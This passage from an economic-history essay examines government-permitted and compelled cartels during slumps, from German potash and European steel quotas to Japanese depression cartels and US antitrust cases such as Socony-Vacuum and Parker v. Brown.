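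According to the Cato Institute, Taylor estimates that the blanket code created about 1.34 million jobs by dividing the work among more people, but cut total hours worked by more than 9 percent. The industry codes then eliminated almost as many jobs. These estimates leave out the growth in money and government spending, which offset much of the loss.

The NIRA's rules ended in May 1935, so they probably did not directly cause low employment in 1939. The Cato Institute puts more weight on the National Labor Relations Act for the later years. By Cole and Ohanian's count, the unionized share of the workforce and the number of strikes both doubled between 1935 and 1939.

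## Permitting or compelling cartels in a slump: Germany and European steel

American firms needed the NIRA partly because their courts, unlike Germany's, would not enforce a cartel agreement. On February 4, 1897, the Reichsgericht, Germany's highest civil court, ruled in favor of an association of Saxon wood-pulp makers who had agreed to sell only through a joint office. One member had sold pulp on its own, and the association sued for the penalty set in their contract. The judges held that the agreement did not violate freedom of trade. They reasoned that when prices fall so low that they threaten to ruin producers, an agreement to hold prices up can serve the public as well as the industry. The ruling still left courts room to strike down cartels that aimed to monopolize a market or exploit consumers.

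After the ruling, German cartels could punish defectors without the expense of a price war, because courts would collect the penalties that members had agreed to pay. German law also tolerated most boycotts, which cartels could use to put pressure on outsiders. But courts could enforce only what firms had signed, and only until the contract expired.

### Potash: a quota for every new mine

The potash industry ran into that limit in 1909. Germany then had nearly all of the world's known deposits of potash, a group of salts used mostly as fertilizer. Its mines had sold through a single syndicate since 1889 and had renewed the contract in 1905 for five years. Talks about the next renewal reached a crisis on June 30, 1909. That night two mines of the Schmidtmann group, Aschersleben and Sollstedt, sold large quantities of potash to American buyers outside the syndicate.

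The German government and parliament intervened with the Potash Act of May 25, 1910, which limited sales, gave each mine a quota and regulated prices. The Werra-Kalibergbau-Museum's description of the *Reichsgesetzblatt 1910*, the volume of statutes that contains the Act, calls the result a compulsory syndicate. Mines that sold more than their quota had to pay a charge on the excess. This charge fell heavily on the new American contracts and led the U.S. government to protest. Later in 1910 the mines formed a new syndicate under the Act.

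The Act had solved the problem of defection but made entry a bigger problem, because a new mine could claim a quota too. Suppose the industry earns 1,000 a year above its running costs, the mines share this equally, and each mine's shaft costs 10 a year to sink and maintain. With 50 mines, each gets 20 and clears 10. That profit attracts more mines until there are 100 and each gets only 10. The industry then spends its whole surplus on shafts, though 50 mines could have dug the same amount. Existing owners also have a reason to add mines, because a second mine raises an owner's share of sales from 2 percent (one mine of 50) to almost 4 percent (two of 51).

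Germany had roughly 70 potash mines in 1910 and about 200 by the end of the First World War. Some of the new mines met growing demand, since output rose from 8.2 million tonnes in 1910 to 11.1 million in 1912, but an increase of about a third did not require nearly three times as many mines. Texas made much the same mistake twenty years later when it set quotas per well.

Owners had dug shafts to get quotas, but a decree of 1921 gave them little reason to keep those shafts open. A mine that shut down voluntarily could keep its quota for decades and have another mine produce it, so an owner with several shafts could concentrate output in the best one without losing any quota. Dozens of shafts closed in the following years, partly because of the decree and partly because Germany had lost the Alsatian deposits, and with them its near-monopoly, to France.

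### From supervision to compulsion

Cartels lost some public support during the hyperinflation of the early 1920s, when many used their terms of sale to shift the risk of a falling currency onto customers. The cartel ordinance of November 2, 1923 created a Cartel Court, which could, at the government's request, annul an agreement that endangered the economy or the common good. The ordinance also let members leave a cartel for an important reason. It did not prohibit cartels, and the Reichsgericht later confirmed that they could still go to court like anyone else.

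Section 9 of the ordinance required a cartel to get the consent of the Cartel Court's president before seizing a member's deposit or organizing a boycott. A *Memorandum* (1942) translates a 1930s decision in a case that a radio manufacturer brought against the Association of the Radio Industry and Telefunken, a large electrical company. The court found that the two had violated section 9 by carrying out a contract between them without the president's consent. The only payment it ordered was a court fee of 2,500 reichsmarks, probably a small sum for Telefunken.

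The Nazi government went from supervising cartels to ordering them. Under a law of July 15, 1933, the economics minister could combine firms into a cartel, force outsiders to join an existing one, and prohibit new plants or the expansion of old ones. Roosevelt had signed the NIRA a month earlier, and both laws could bind firms that had never agreed to a limit. However, an American code usually began with a draft from the industry and had to survive legal challenges, while the German minister could impose a cartel without an industry draft or a court's approval. German firms that wanted protection from new competitors could benefit greatly from this law, but they depended on a government that also wanted to direct them. The system ended with Germany's defeat, after which the Allied occupation authorities banned cartels.

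### The structural crisis cartel

West Germany passed its own competition act in 1957. It prohibited cartels in general but made several exceptions, one of them for structural crisis cartels. To get an exemption, the applicants had to show that

- they produced or processed goods, rather than only trading in them;
- their sales had dropped because of a lasting change in demand;
- they needed the agreement to adapt their capacity to demand in a planned way;
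- the agreement took account of the wider economy and the public interest.

An ordinary recession failed the second test, and an agreement that only held up prices until business improved failed the third. The Federal Cartel Office, which enforced the act, granted very few of these exemptions. One went to makers of welded steel mesh for reinforced concrete in 1983. (Japan's depression cartels, by contrast, were meant for temporary slumps.)

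The Federal Cartel Office's *Act against Restraints on Competition* (1998), an English translation of the revised law, still includes the exception in section 6. *Ministererlaubnis für Kartellfälle*, an article on section 8, explains that the economics minister could also permit a cartel for overriding reasons of the common good, or if most firms in an industry were in immediate danger of failing. A 2005 amendment removed both sections and brought German law into line with European rules, which have a general exemption for agreements whose benefits outweigh their harm to competition.

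Those rules had already stopped one plan involving German firms. Western Europe's textile industry had declined in the 1960s, and in 1972 the ten largest makers of polyester fibers applied to the European Commission for a structural crisis cartel. *A European Structural Crisis Cartel as Solution to a Sectoral Depression?* reports that the Commission refused but that the idea stayed under discussion. In 1984 the Commission approved an agreement among synthetic fiber makers to close capacity.

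The Commission has been more willing to accept agreements to close capacity than agreements to limit output. Van de Walle de Ghelcke (2012), in a conference presentation on crisis cartels, describes an acceptable restructuring agreement as one that reduces capacity without controlling output or prices, covers most of the market and lasts for a limited time. The overcapacity must have been prolonged and affected all the firms involved. According to Oxera's *Competition law enforcement in times of crisis* (2013), the Commission starts from the view that market forces should remove excess capacity, but may make an exception when the excess is structural.

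In late 2008, Greece's five strongest fish-farming companies notified the competition authority of a six-month agreement. They said that overproduction, especially of sea bream, had pushed prices well below cost. Each week they would set desirable sales quantities for each company and a range of prices. The agriculture minister supported them, but the competition authority opened an investigation, ruled that the agreement was meant to stabilize prices rather than restructure the industry, and fined the five companies about €678,000 in total.

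Vitzilaiou, who represented one of the five companies, objects in *Crisis Cartels: For Better or For Worse?* (2011) that this approach is too rigid for a severe recession, when even temporary overcapacity may not correct itself. She adds that subsidies, the usual alternative, also distort competition, and that a country in Greece's position could not afford them. Her point about subsidies is fair, but the agreement would have been a poor remedy for overcapacity because it did not require anyone to close a fish farm. European judges have been just as unsympathetic to hardship as an excuse. In a 1992 case that she cites, the court observed that cartels generally form when an industry is in trouble, so a discount for hard times would reduce almost every fine. Ireland's beef processors later tested the same rules with a plan to pay some plants to leave the industry.

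### Steel quotas, 1980 to 1988

The Commission imposed output quotas on the steel industry while it was refusing to let private firms set their own. It could do so because coal and steel had their own treaty, signed in 1951. Article 58, reproduced in EUR-Lex's *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community*, applied when demand fell and the Commission found a "manifest crisis" that milder measures could not resolve. The Commission then had to consult a committee of producers, workers and users and get the assent of the Council of member governments. If the Council agreed, the Commission had to establish production quotas.

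The European Commission tried milder measures before imposing compulsory steel quotas in October 1980. As European Voice (1995) recounts, it set prices for certain products in 1977, and a voluntary agreement to restrain output collapsed in 1980. By then European steel prices were 15 to 20 percent below those in the United States and Japan.

Each firm's quota was based on its reference production, a measure of its output during a period of high output in the preceding years. Every quarter, the Commission set a percentage cut for each type of product. If a firm's reference production was 1 million tonnes and the cut was 20 percent, it could produce 800,000 tonnes. This rewarded firms for their past size. A company that had recently built an efficient mill and hadn't yet filled it with orders got a quota that was small relative to its capacity.

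Klöckner, a German steelmaker with a modern mill in Bremen, was in that position and refused to keep to its quota. It argued in the European Court of Justice that the formula treated it unfairly, and lost. Hansard's *HC Deb 18 February 1983 vol 37 cc293-4W* (1983) records a list of the fines up to February 1983 that a government minister gave the British Parliament. Of the 18 companies fined for producing too much, 11 were Italian and 4 were German. The fines totalled 45.6 million ECU (the European currency unit, a forerunner of the euro), of which Klöckner owed 33.4 million, or 73 percent.

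Most of the fines on the list are exact multiples of 75 ECU, the standard charge for each tonne above the quota. At that rate, Klöckner exceeded its quotas by about 445,000 tonnes and Krupp, another German steelmaker, by less than 10,000. A flat charge deters some firms more than others. Suppose steel sells for 300 ECU a tonne and a mill with idle equipment can make another tonne for 200. The mill gains 100 and pays a fine of 75, so it should keep producing even if inspectors catch every tonne. A mill with costs of 240 gains only 60 and should stop. The firms most tempted to break the limit were therefore those with low running costs and unused capacity, as in Alexander's account of the NIRA codes.

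The number of companies fined rose from two for the last quarter of 1980 to nine for the third quarter of 1981, then dropped to one for the fourth. The drop may mean that firms had started to comply, but other proceedings were still under way. One company accounted for most of the fines, and the quota system survived its resistance. Under the NIRA, violators went unpunished and others followed their example. The Commission, by contrast, knew who the producers were, could compare their output with a published formula, and collected fines that the court upheld.

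The quotas could limit how much steel firms made, but they did not close mills. *The Applicability of the ECSC-Cartel Prohibition (Article 65) During a "Manifest Crisis"* describes how most member states used large subsidies to shield their steelmakers from capacity cuts that the market would otherwise have forced on them. According to Hansard's *HC Deb 30 June 1981 vol 7 c343W* (1981), the ministers agreed in June 1981 to phase out state aid that broke the treaty and to link it to reductions in capacity. They also continued the compulsory quotas for two kinds of steel bar.

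Steelmakers closed roughly 30 million tonnes of hot-rolling capacity in the first half of the 1980s, nearly a fifth of the total. It is hard to say how much of this the quotas caused. They kept prices up, which may have made closures easier to finance and easier for unions to accept, but higher prices also kept weak mills open. The rules on aid are a more direct explanation, since governments had to secure closures in return for permission to subsidize.

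The quotas ended in mid-1988, after demand had recovered. Within a few years, despite the closures, excess production was pushing prices down again and the Commission was back in talks with the industry. Some of the cooperation also outlived its legal basis. In its *Commission Decision of 18 July 1990*, on collusion among stainless steel makers, the European Commission noted that Eurofer, the producers' association, had played an active role during the manifest crisis. A 1994 decision against a cartel in steel beams, available on EUR-Lex, records that the industry still called beams "Category III", a label from the crisis measures. The label is weak evidence, and steelmakers had formed cartels long before 1980. But officials had helped these firms compare output and divide the market for nearly eight years, which very likely made private collusion easier afterward.

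### Do crisis cartels close surplus plants?

The main defense of crisis cartels is that an industry with too many plants closes them badly if left alone. Kokkoris, a competition lawyer, argues in *Should Crisis Cartels Exist amid Crises?* (2010) that the plants that close may not be the least efficient. An efficient firm with heavy debts can fail before an inefficient one backed by a rich parent company or a government. He expects agreements among competitors to give better results in the long run.

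A variant of the four-firm example shows the appeal of this argument and its weak point. Suppose a slump reduces demand to P = 80 − Q. Each unit still costs 10 to make, and keeping a plant open now costs its owner another 300 per period.

| | Price | Total output | Profit of each open plant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four plants compete | 24 | 56 | −104 |
| One closes, three compete | 27.5 | 52.5 | 6 |
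| Four plants share an output quota | 45 | 35 | 6 |

The market can support only three of the four plants. Each owner would rather earn 6 as one of the three than close and earn nothing, so all four may stay open, losing 104 each while they wait for another to close. An agreement on which plant closes would end the wait and save 300 per period in upkeep, while raising the price only from 24 to 27.5.

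An output quota gives the owners the same profit but keeps the fourth plant open, and customers pay 45 to support it. Once the quota is in place, no owner has a reason to leave, and if it lapses before demand recovers, the losses return. Subsidies also discourage exit. If each government covers its own plant's loss of 104, all four stay open, but taxpayers bear the cost and the price remains at 24.

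The case for orderly exit supports agreements to close plants, but most of the crisis cartels in this history were not such agreements. The Potash Act rewarded owners for opening mines, and in steel the closures were tied to conditions on state aid. The 1984 agreement on synthetic fibers fits the case better because it dealt with capacity from the start.

Evidence from the collapse of legal cartels also suggests that cartels delay exit. *The Impact of Cartels on Productivity* (Imahie, Nishida and colleagues, 2026) examines ready-mixed concrete in Japan, where the law permits cartels in that industry. It compares changes in productivity at plants whose cartel had collapsed with changes at other plants over the same period. Productivity rose after a collapse, both at individual plants and in the local market as a whole. It rose most at plants that had been less productive, as one would expect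 if cartels had let weak plants get by without improving. If that explanation is right, productivity should also have fallen when a cartel formed, at least after some time, but it did not. Not all of these cartels were responses to a slump, so the study bears on exit only indirectly.

There is very little evidence on crisis cartels. The economist Simon Evenett wrote the background paper for an OECD debate on them in February 2011, reviewing earlier cases in today's developed economies. Sun, Liu and Cao (2011) summarize his review in their official report on the meeting for Taiwan's competition authority. Steep price falls tended to set off crisis cartels, and governments usually did more than permit them. Where foreign competition was significant, governments typically acted against imports first. Evenett found that nobody had tried to estimate the cartels' harm to buyers or the size of their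 benefits. He saw too little evidence to conclude that they worked or were the most efficient remedy.

This gap counts against the defenders more than the critics, because the firms asking for an exemption are the ones claiming a benefit. When an authority does check the facts, it may find that the claim of a crisis is weak. In 1998 Taiwan's synthetic fiber makers asked to cut output jointly because of a recession. Sun and colleagues report that the authority found the economy had slowed, but the industry's own demand and sales were still growing and its stocks had not risen much. It refused the request because each firm could adjust its output on its own.

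The OECD concluded that governments have alternatives to crisis cartels, and that any cartel they exempt should have a finite lifetime and be reviewed against criteria set in advance. The European steel quotas had a form of time limit, since they had to be renewed repeatedly. But the governments that had to approve each renewal also owned or subsidized many of the mills, and they kept the emergency quotas in force for almost eight years.

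## Steering output through permits and informal pressure: Japan

Japan, like Germany, had no general ban on cartels before the Second World War. It prohibited them afterward, then made so many exceptions that more than a thousand legal cartels existed at the peak. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) also advised firms to produce less, often without legal power to compel them. Scholars disagree about whether firms followed this advice because they feared the ministry or because they had asked for the advice themselves.

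### Legal permits

The Important Industries Control Law of 1931 covered industries that the commerce ministry selected, five at first and eventually 24. Ohata and Kurosawa, in *Policy transfer and its limits*, explain that a cartel had to register if it included more than half of an industry's firms. If it included more than two-thirds, the ministry could order the remaining firms to follow the cartel's rules. Shinji Yoshino, who designed the law, told critics in parliament that registration would also deter cartels from abusing their power. In every authorized industry except cement, an influential cartel already existed, so the law mainly helped existing cartels control outsiders. During the war the state replaced the cartels with associations that rationed supplies.

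The American occupation authorities pushed through the Antimonopoly Act of 1947, which banned cartels and created a Fair Trade Commission to enforce the ban. In 1953, a year after the occupation ended, parliament added two exceptions. Firms could form a depression cartel to limit output, capacity or prices if the Fair Trade Commission approved it. According to Yoshikawa (1983), in *Fair Trade Commission vs. MITI*, the applicants had to show that

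- the price of their product had fallen below its average cost of production;
- most of the producers would have difficulty staying in business;
- they could not solve the problem by making their own operations more efficient.

The four plants in the earlier slump example would meet the first condition, because they sell at 24 and their average cost, including upkeep, is about 31. The second exception, for rationalization cartels, let firms agree on technology, product types or shared facilities to cut costs or improve quality.

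MITI worried that the Fair Trade Commission would apply these conditions too strictly, so it promoted special laws under which the responsible ministry usually approved cartels itself. From 1953 to March 1982, firms formed 19,762 cartels under such laws and only 265 under the two exceptions in the Antimonopoly Act. The number in existence at any one time was much lower, peaking at 1,079 in 1966, according to Ohata and Kurosawa. One of the special laws covered barbers and public baths. Small businesses, exporters and importers accounted for most of the growth in cartels, so the total is a poor guide to how much heavy industry restrained its output.

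| Law | Who gave permission | Power over outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Important Industries Control Law, 1931 | Commerce ministry | Yes, if the cartel had more than two-thirds of firms |
| Antimonopoly Act exceptions, 1953 | Fair Trade Commission | None |
| Depressed-industry laws, 1978 and 1983 | MITI, after consulting the Fair Trade Commission | None |

The 1978 law let firms in declining industries agree on which capacity to scrap, and its 1983 successor also allowed joint production and sales. The argument for such agreements was that they made exit orderly, as defenders of European crisis cartels also argued. Upham (1996), in *Privatized Regulation*, reports that MITI and the industries also wanted powers over imports and firms outside the agreements, but dropped these demands when the Fair Trade Commission and the U.S. government objected.

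### Advice with a threat behind it

Administrative guidance was a way to limit output without any of these permits. MITI usually based it on a single sentence about the ministry's purpose in the law that had established it. A recommended production cut typically worked like this:

1. The firms, often through their trade association, asked the ministry to act. Ohata and Kurosawa report that most of the well-known cases began with such a request.
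2. The ministry chose a total. When the price of cotton yarn was falling in 1952, MITI recommended that the major spinning mills limit their combined output to 150,000 bales a month.
3. It suggested a maximum output to each firm.
4. It told firms what a refusal might cost them. In the cotton case, MITI declared that it would reduce the raw cotton import quota of any mill that ignored its advice.
5. The firms cut production. All the mills complied in 1952, and Yoshikawa reports that the price of yarn soon stabilized.

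The threat depended on Japan's shortage of foreign currency. Firms needed an official allocation to pay for imports, so a mill that lawfully ignored the recommendation could still be left unable to buy cotton.

Miwa and Ramseyer (2002), in *Capitalist Politicians, Socialist Bureaucrats?*, doubt that MITI had this kind of discretion. They point out that the law required MITI to allocate currency for cotton according to each firm's registered spindles, the machines that spin the yarn. Hundreds of small firms also spun cotton illegally on unregistered spindles, and by 1961 they made nearly 15 percent of the industry's output. This is good evidence that control over the industry was incomplete, but it may not settle what happened in 1952, because the first law on textile equipment that Ohata and Kurosawa list dates from 1956.

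MITI's leverage shrank as Japan opened its economy. Importers could bring in 44 percent of goods by volume without restriction in 1960 and 92 percent by 1963. In 1964 MITI agreed with the Fair Trade Commission that industries should generally use depression cartels instead of guidance, but the steelmakers went back to guidance a year later.

### The Sumitomo Metals dispute

In early 1965 demand for steel was weak, and the six largest producers discussed a joint cut. A private agreement would have been illegal and impossible to enforce, and a depression cartel would have been legal but still not binding. So the companies asked MITI to endorse their plan, hoping that this would protect them from prosecution and hold everyone to the limit.

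In July the companies agreed to limit production to 90 percent of what it had been from October 1964 to March 1965. Sumitomo Metals went along reluctantly. It had invested heavily in new equipment and exported more than its rivals, so it wanted the quotas to cover only steel sold in Japan. In November, after months of fruitless negotiation, it announced that it would stop complying. MITI responded on November 19 by threatening to limit the company's imports of coking coal, which steelmakers need for their furnaces. Sumitomo threatened to sue.

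In most accounts, Sumitomo then gave in. The legal scholar Frank Upham wrote in a 1987 book that Sumitomo's president had to visit the other steelmakers and promise to cooperate, and that the company won only a minor concession. Miwa and Ramseyer reviewed newspapers from the time and concluded that Sumitomo had won.

Their figures make the coal threat look weak. Sumitomo had two months' supply in reserve and planned to produce about 10 percent more than its quota. If MITI allocated enough coal for the quota, the reserve would cover the extra production for 20 months (2/0.1). To exhaust the reserve in six months, MITI would have had to withhold about a third of the coal Sumitomo needed, but it allocated the full amount for the quota.

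Sumitomo had exceeded its quota for the last quarter of 1965 by 88,000 tons, of which it had exported 55,000. Under the settlement of January 1966, the industry ignored the exports and deducted only the other 33,000 tons from Sumitomo's next quota. That summer the company announced it would not accept limits beyond September, and MITI ended them in August.

Sumitomo clearly got its main demand, but it also accepted a deduction for the extra steel it had sold at home, and the domestic cartel survived for another seven months. The end of the limits in August is weaker evidence of Sumitomo's power than it appears, because demand had recovered by then and the industry had less need for them. Upham later added that Sumitomo, which had prided itself on employing no former MITI officials, hired its first one immediately after the dispute. The company may have concluded that having an ally at the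 ministry would be easier than fighting it again.

Oil refiners had a similar dispute at about the same time. Idemitsu, a large refiner, refused to follow the limits that the other companies had set through their trade association, and the association asked MITI to make it comply. According to Miwa and Ramseyer, MITI pleaded and negotiated but never threatened to punish the company, and had given up the limits by September 1966.

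### Building capacity to win a quota

The spindle rule gave mills a reason to buy equipment they did not need, much as the quotas per well in Texas and per mine in German potash had done. Mills could sell the extra cotton in a busy resale market instead of spinning it.

Suppose the four firms in the original example share the cartel output of 45 units in proportion to their capacity. Each has 25 units of capacity, which cost 10 per unit in every period, and gets a quota of 11.25. If one firm adds 5 units, its quota becomes

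45 × 30/105 = 12.86.

It sells 1.61 more units at a profit of 45 each and earns an extra 72, while the new capacity costs 50. The other three lose part of their quotas and have the same reason to expand. Once all four have added 5 units, each is back to a quota of 11.25 units and pays 50 more per period for equipment it does not need.

They do not stop there. With equal firms of capacity k, one more unit of capacity raises a firm's share of the total by 3/(16k). The whole quota is worth 45 × 45 = 2,025, so expansion pays until

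2,025 × 3/(16k) = 10,

or k = 38. Each firm then has more than three times the capacity it uses, and spends 380 of its 506 in profit on it. With n firms, the fraction they spend in this way is (n − 1)/n, so ten firms would waste even more of the profit. Cheaper equipment does not help, because firms simply buy more of it.

A quota based on past output, like the one in steel, avoids this race but gives firms a reason to produce as much as possible before the next reference period. The steel quota also put Sumitomo, with its new equipment, in the same position as Klöckner under the European steel quotas.

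The government and the industries also tried to solve the problem by limiting investment. In the short slump of 1964, petrochemical firms agreed to restrict new ethylene plants based on a demand forecast they had discussed with officials. Pulp and ferro-alloy producers copied the arrangement. For the oil industry, a judgment on the Courts of Japan website lists disputes over how to allocate output and restrictions on running newly built equipment.

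It is hard to say how much capacity Japanese firms built to get larger quotas. Ohata and Kurosawa offer the simpler explanation that firms widely expected their markets to keep expanding. Those expectations were mostly right until the early 1970s. Quotas based on capacity would have strengthened the incentive to build, but they were probably not the main reason firms built.

### When guidance excused a cartel

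In 1973, as oil prices rose sharply, Japan's oil companies repeatedly agreed to raise the prices of their products. The Fair Trade Commission asked prosecutors to charge twelve companies and their trade association, the first time it had sought criminal penalties for a cartel. The defendants said they had followed MITI's guidance. They had a better argument than the steelmakers would have had, because a 1962 oil industry law authorized MITI to review production plans and advise refiners to cut output.

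The Tokyo High Court decided the cases on September 26, 1980. It held that guidance to each company separately was generally legal, but guidance that invited companies to act together was not. Yoshikawa reports that the court convicted the twelve companies of fixing prices, fined them and gave their executives suspended prison sentences of four to ten months. The court also found that the trade association had illegally divided refining volumes among its members, but acquitted the association because it had good reason to believe this was allowed.

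The Supreme Court's judgment of February 1984, available from the Courts of Japan, acquitted two of the companies and one executive and dismissed the other appeals. The court accepted that an agreement on prices could be lawful if firms made it to cooperate with lawful guidance. The guidance had to respond to a real need, use reasonable methods and not conflict in substance with the basic aims of the Antimonopoly Act. This did not help the remaining defendants, who had agreed among themselves to raise prices as far as MITI would permit and were using the ministry's approval to carry out their own plan.

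A firm could no longer assume that a ministry's approval would protect it, which removed one of the two advantages the steelmakers had hoped for in 1965. But the court left room for some cooperation, so Miwa and Ramseyer go too far when they sum up the case law by saying that following MITI's informal instructions was a crime.

The other advantage, enforcement against a reluctant member, also had little support in court. In 1969 the Tokyo District Court ruled that MITI could not refuse an export permit for reasons outside the economic purposes of the trade law. The mayor of a Tokyo suburb was later convicted for denying water to a developer who would not donate to local schools. Miwa and Ramseyer conclude that officials could not use their power in one area to force obedience in another.

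These rulings are strong evidence about the law but weaker evidence about what firms believed in the 1950s and early 1960s, because most of the rulings came later. A right to sue is also less useful if it takes years to exercise. The head of Yamato Transport, a large trucking company, said that the transport ministry could stall a license application for up to five years before a court would hear a complaint. Yet in the three cases where Yamato sued, it had its license within a year. MITI's threats probably worked best on firms that needed something from it soon and had never tested whether it could carry them out.

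### Trade associations and cheap imports

The depressed-industry cartels of the 1970s and 1980s could not legally compel firms to comply, so the simple theory predicts that they would fail, and some did. Aluminum production fell by 97 percent in the decade from 1977, as expensive electricity made Japanese smelters uncompetitive. Small steel mills could not sustain a cartel because the more efficient mills kept breaking the limits.

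The political scientist Mark Tilton argues in *Restrained Trade* that in cement, by contrast, trade associations kept domestic prices high and sometimes blocked imports directly. According to Upham's summary of his evidence, published cement prices in Japan from 1986 to 1993 averaged 68 percent above import prices and 154 percent above Japan's export prices, yet imports had only 1.2 percent of the market in 1992.

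The associations achieved this through a boycott. Builders agreed to buy only from members of the cement association, and cement makers refused to supply any builder, trucker or concrete company that handled imported cement. A builder could save a great deal per ton by buying imports but risked losing its regular supply. Builders could also afford the higher domestic price because they rigged their bids for public works. MITI contributed mainly by organizing the ready-mixed concrete industry, which had more than 4,000 companies by 1977 and could easily have undermined the arrangement. From 1976 the ministry helped these companies form cooperatives that shared forecasts, scrapped capacity and sold jointly.

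But the price gap does not measure the cartel's profit. Published prices can be higher than what customers pay, and Japanese cement was expensive to make. If imports cost 100 and a domestic producer with a cost of 150 charges 168, its price is 68 percent above the import price but only 12 percent above its own cost. Economists who later estimated the costs of individual cement plants found that the government's capacity-cutting programs did not raise markups. They also found that firms were already inclined to scrap inefficient plants and continued to do so under the programs.

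These results are compatible with Tilton's, because he compares Japanese prices with foreign ones, while they show how markups differed with and without the government's programs. A boycott that worked equally well before and during a program would not affect that difference. Quite possibly, the private boycott protected cement makers and the official program added little to their profits.

Tilton agrees with Miwa and Ramseyer more than their conclusions suggest. Both accounts hold that the firms wanted the cartel and that MITI could not have created one against their will. They differ on how much MITI's help mattered. In steel, where a large producer wanted to leave, MITI had little means of keeping it in the cartel. In cement, builders and suppliers could punish a defector, and MITI only had to bring them together.

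### Why Japan repealed the exemptions

Freer trade gradually weakened the domestic cartels by moving the price of basic materials in Japan closer to the world price. The industries that led the economy by then, such as cars and electronics, competed on product design and had less use for output limits. Ohata and Kurosawa add that the permitted cartels had tended to keep firms from leaving their markets, the opposite of what officials intended.

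The Fair Trade Commission also became harder to ignore. After the oil scandal, a 1977 amendment required it to charge manufacturers 2 percent of the sales they made during an illegal cartel. The charge was a weak deterrent by itself. In the four-firm example, each cartel member has sales of 619 and would pay about 12 for an agreement that raises its profit by 182. Pressure from the United States, which had a large trade deficit with Japan, probably did more to change the government's mind.

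The Fair Trade Commission approved its last depression cartel in 1989. Parliament repealed or amended about 20 of the special laws in 1997 and abolished the two exceptions in the Antimonopoly Act in July 1999. Some private arrangements continued after the permits ended. In a 1990 case, the Fair Trade Commission fined cement makers $96 million for fixing prices without permission but took no action against their boycott of imports.

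## When the law treats a restraint as the state's own act

Japan's Supreme Court left firms some room to agree on prices in cooperation with a ministry's lawful guidance. American courts have been stricter. A federal official's encouragement protects competitors only if Congress has provided for it, and a U.S. state's approval protects them only if the restraint is really the state's own policy.

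### Industry drafts and official encouragement

The defendants in *A. L. A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* (1935) slaughtered chickens in New York and sold them to retailers. Prosecutors charged them with breaking the NIRA code for live poultry by underpaying workers, selling an unfit chicken and letting customers pick individual birds from a coop. The government argued that the national crisis made cooperation necessary and that the people who knew an industry best had proposed its code. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments. It reasoned that the codes were laws, because they bound firms that had never agreed to them and violations were crimes, and that Congress could not let trade associations write laws, however well they knew their industry.

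The President's approval did not solve the problem, because the Act gave him almost no standard for judging a code. He had to find that the association was representative, that the code was not designed to promote monopoly, and that it would further the Act's aims, which ranged from reducing unemployment to conserving natural resources. In *Panama Refining*, the hot-oil case, Congress had at least defined what the President could ban. The Court also contrasted the codes with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforced a similarly broad standard but had to hear evidence and make findings that courts could review.

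Industry can still help write regulations. The Court noted that Congress had drawn on miners' customs for the rules on mining claims, and on similar help from industry to set the height of the bars that couple railroad cars. In 1940 it upheld a law under which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission decided whether to adopt them. The Court objected to giving an industry the final decision, and to letting an official approve an industry's draft without any real standard.

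The oil executives in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co., Inc.* (1940) had received something much like Japanese administrative guidance. In July 1934 Harold Ickes, who administered the petroleum code, asked Charles Arnott, a vice president of Socony-Vacuum, to set up committees that would end local price wars. Arnott thought retail prices could not hold while small refiners were dumping gasoline they had no room to store. In early 1935 he and other executives arranged for the large companies to buy it. They expected about 17 refiners in and around Oklahoma and Kansas to have 600 to 700 tank cars of surplus a month. Each large company chose at least one of these refiners as its "dancing partner" and took responsibility for buying that refiner's surplus.

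These purchases could affect the price of far more gasoline than the companies bought. Spot sales, which are single sales at the day's price, made up less than 5 percent of the gasoline sold in the Midwest. But wholesalers supplied about half the gasoline that went to service stations there, and their contracts with the large companies tied the price to the spot market.

The Supreme Court reinstated the convictions that an appeals court had overturned. It held that price-fixing is illegal per se, so judges do not ask whether it was reasonable or cured some other evil. Officials may have known of the purchases and "winked at them," but that gave the companies no immunity, because Congress had required the President's approval under the NIRA. Ickes had approved four earlier buying programs but not this one. Even his approval would have lapsed with the NIRA in June 1935, and the companies, which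 had met after the *Schechter* decision and decided to continue, kept buying into 1936.

The result was hard on executives who were pursuing a goal Ickes had set for them. The code's planning committee had even paid some of the program's expenses. But if informal encouragement were enough for antitrust immunity, any official could suspend the antitrust laws by writing a letter, without a public hearing or a time limit.

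### When a state adopts the restraint

In 1940 California restricted how many raisins its growers could sell, at a time when one part of the state produced almost all the raisins eaten in the United States. State law let ten growers petition a commission to set up a program. The commission held a hearing, and a committee that the state chose from the growers' nominees drafted the rules. The rules took effect once the commission had approved them and 65 percent of the growers, with at least 51 percent of the acreage, had consented. Violators faced fines and imprisonment.

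Growers could sell 30 percent of their standard raisins through ordinary channels. They had to deliver another 50 percent to a pool that the committee sold without undercutting the market, and at least 20 percent to a surplus pool, mostly for by-products. The price rose from $45 a ton to $55 or more. Growers also received advances of $50 to $55 a ton for the larger pool and $25 to $27.50 for the surplus. After a certificate fee of $2.50 per ton on the freely sold part, a grower would have collected about $46 to $49 at once for each ton of the crop, plus any later proceeds from the pools. The program therefore cost growers little even in the short run. Buyers paid for it through the higher price, and 90 to 95 percent of the crop was shipped out of the state.

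A grower and packer named Brown sued to stop the program. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), Chief Justice Stone assumed that the program would have been illegal if private firms had organized it. But he reasoned that the Sherman Act applied to private combinations, and that nothing in its text or history suggested Congress had meant to restrain the states. The growers' vote did not change this, because it was only a condition the state had placed on its own regulation. Stone added that a state cannot give firms immunity simply by authorizing them to violate the Act.

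California exceeded that limit with wine. Producers or wholesalers filed prices with the state, and a wholesaler that charged less could lose its license. In *California Retail Liquor Dealers Assn. v. Midcal Aluminum, Inc* (1980), a wholesaler that had sold 27 cases of Gallo wine too cheaply challenged the system and won. The Supreme Court applied two conditions for immunity, which lawyers now call the *Midcal* test:

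- the state must have clearly stated the restraint as its policy;
- the state must actively supervise that policy.

California met the first condition but failed the second, because it enforced prices that the producers set and neither reviewed whether they were reasonable nor monitored the market. Texas prorationing would very likely pass this test, since the Railroad Commission held hearings and set the allowables itself. The private quotas at the Yates field would not have passed before the state took them over.

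A harder case arises when competitors control a state agency. Six of the eight seats on North Carolina's dental board belonged to practicing dentists, whom other dentists elected. In the 2000s dentists complained to the board that people without dental licenses were whitening teeth at lower prices. Few complaints mentioned any danger to customers. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters ordering these competitors to stop. Many of the letters warned that practicing dentistry without a license was a crime, and the competitors left the market. State law did not mention teeth whitening. The board could have proposed a formal rule, but an independent commission would have reviewed it.

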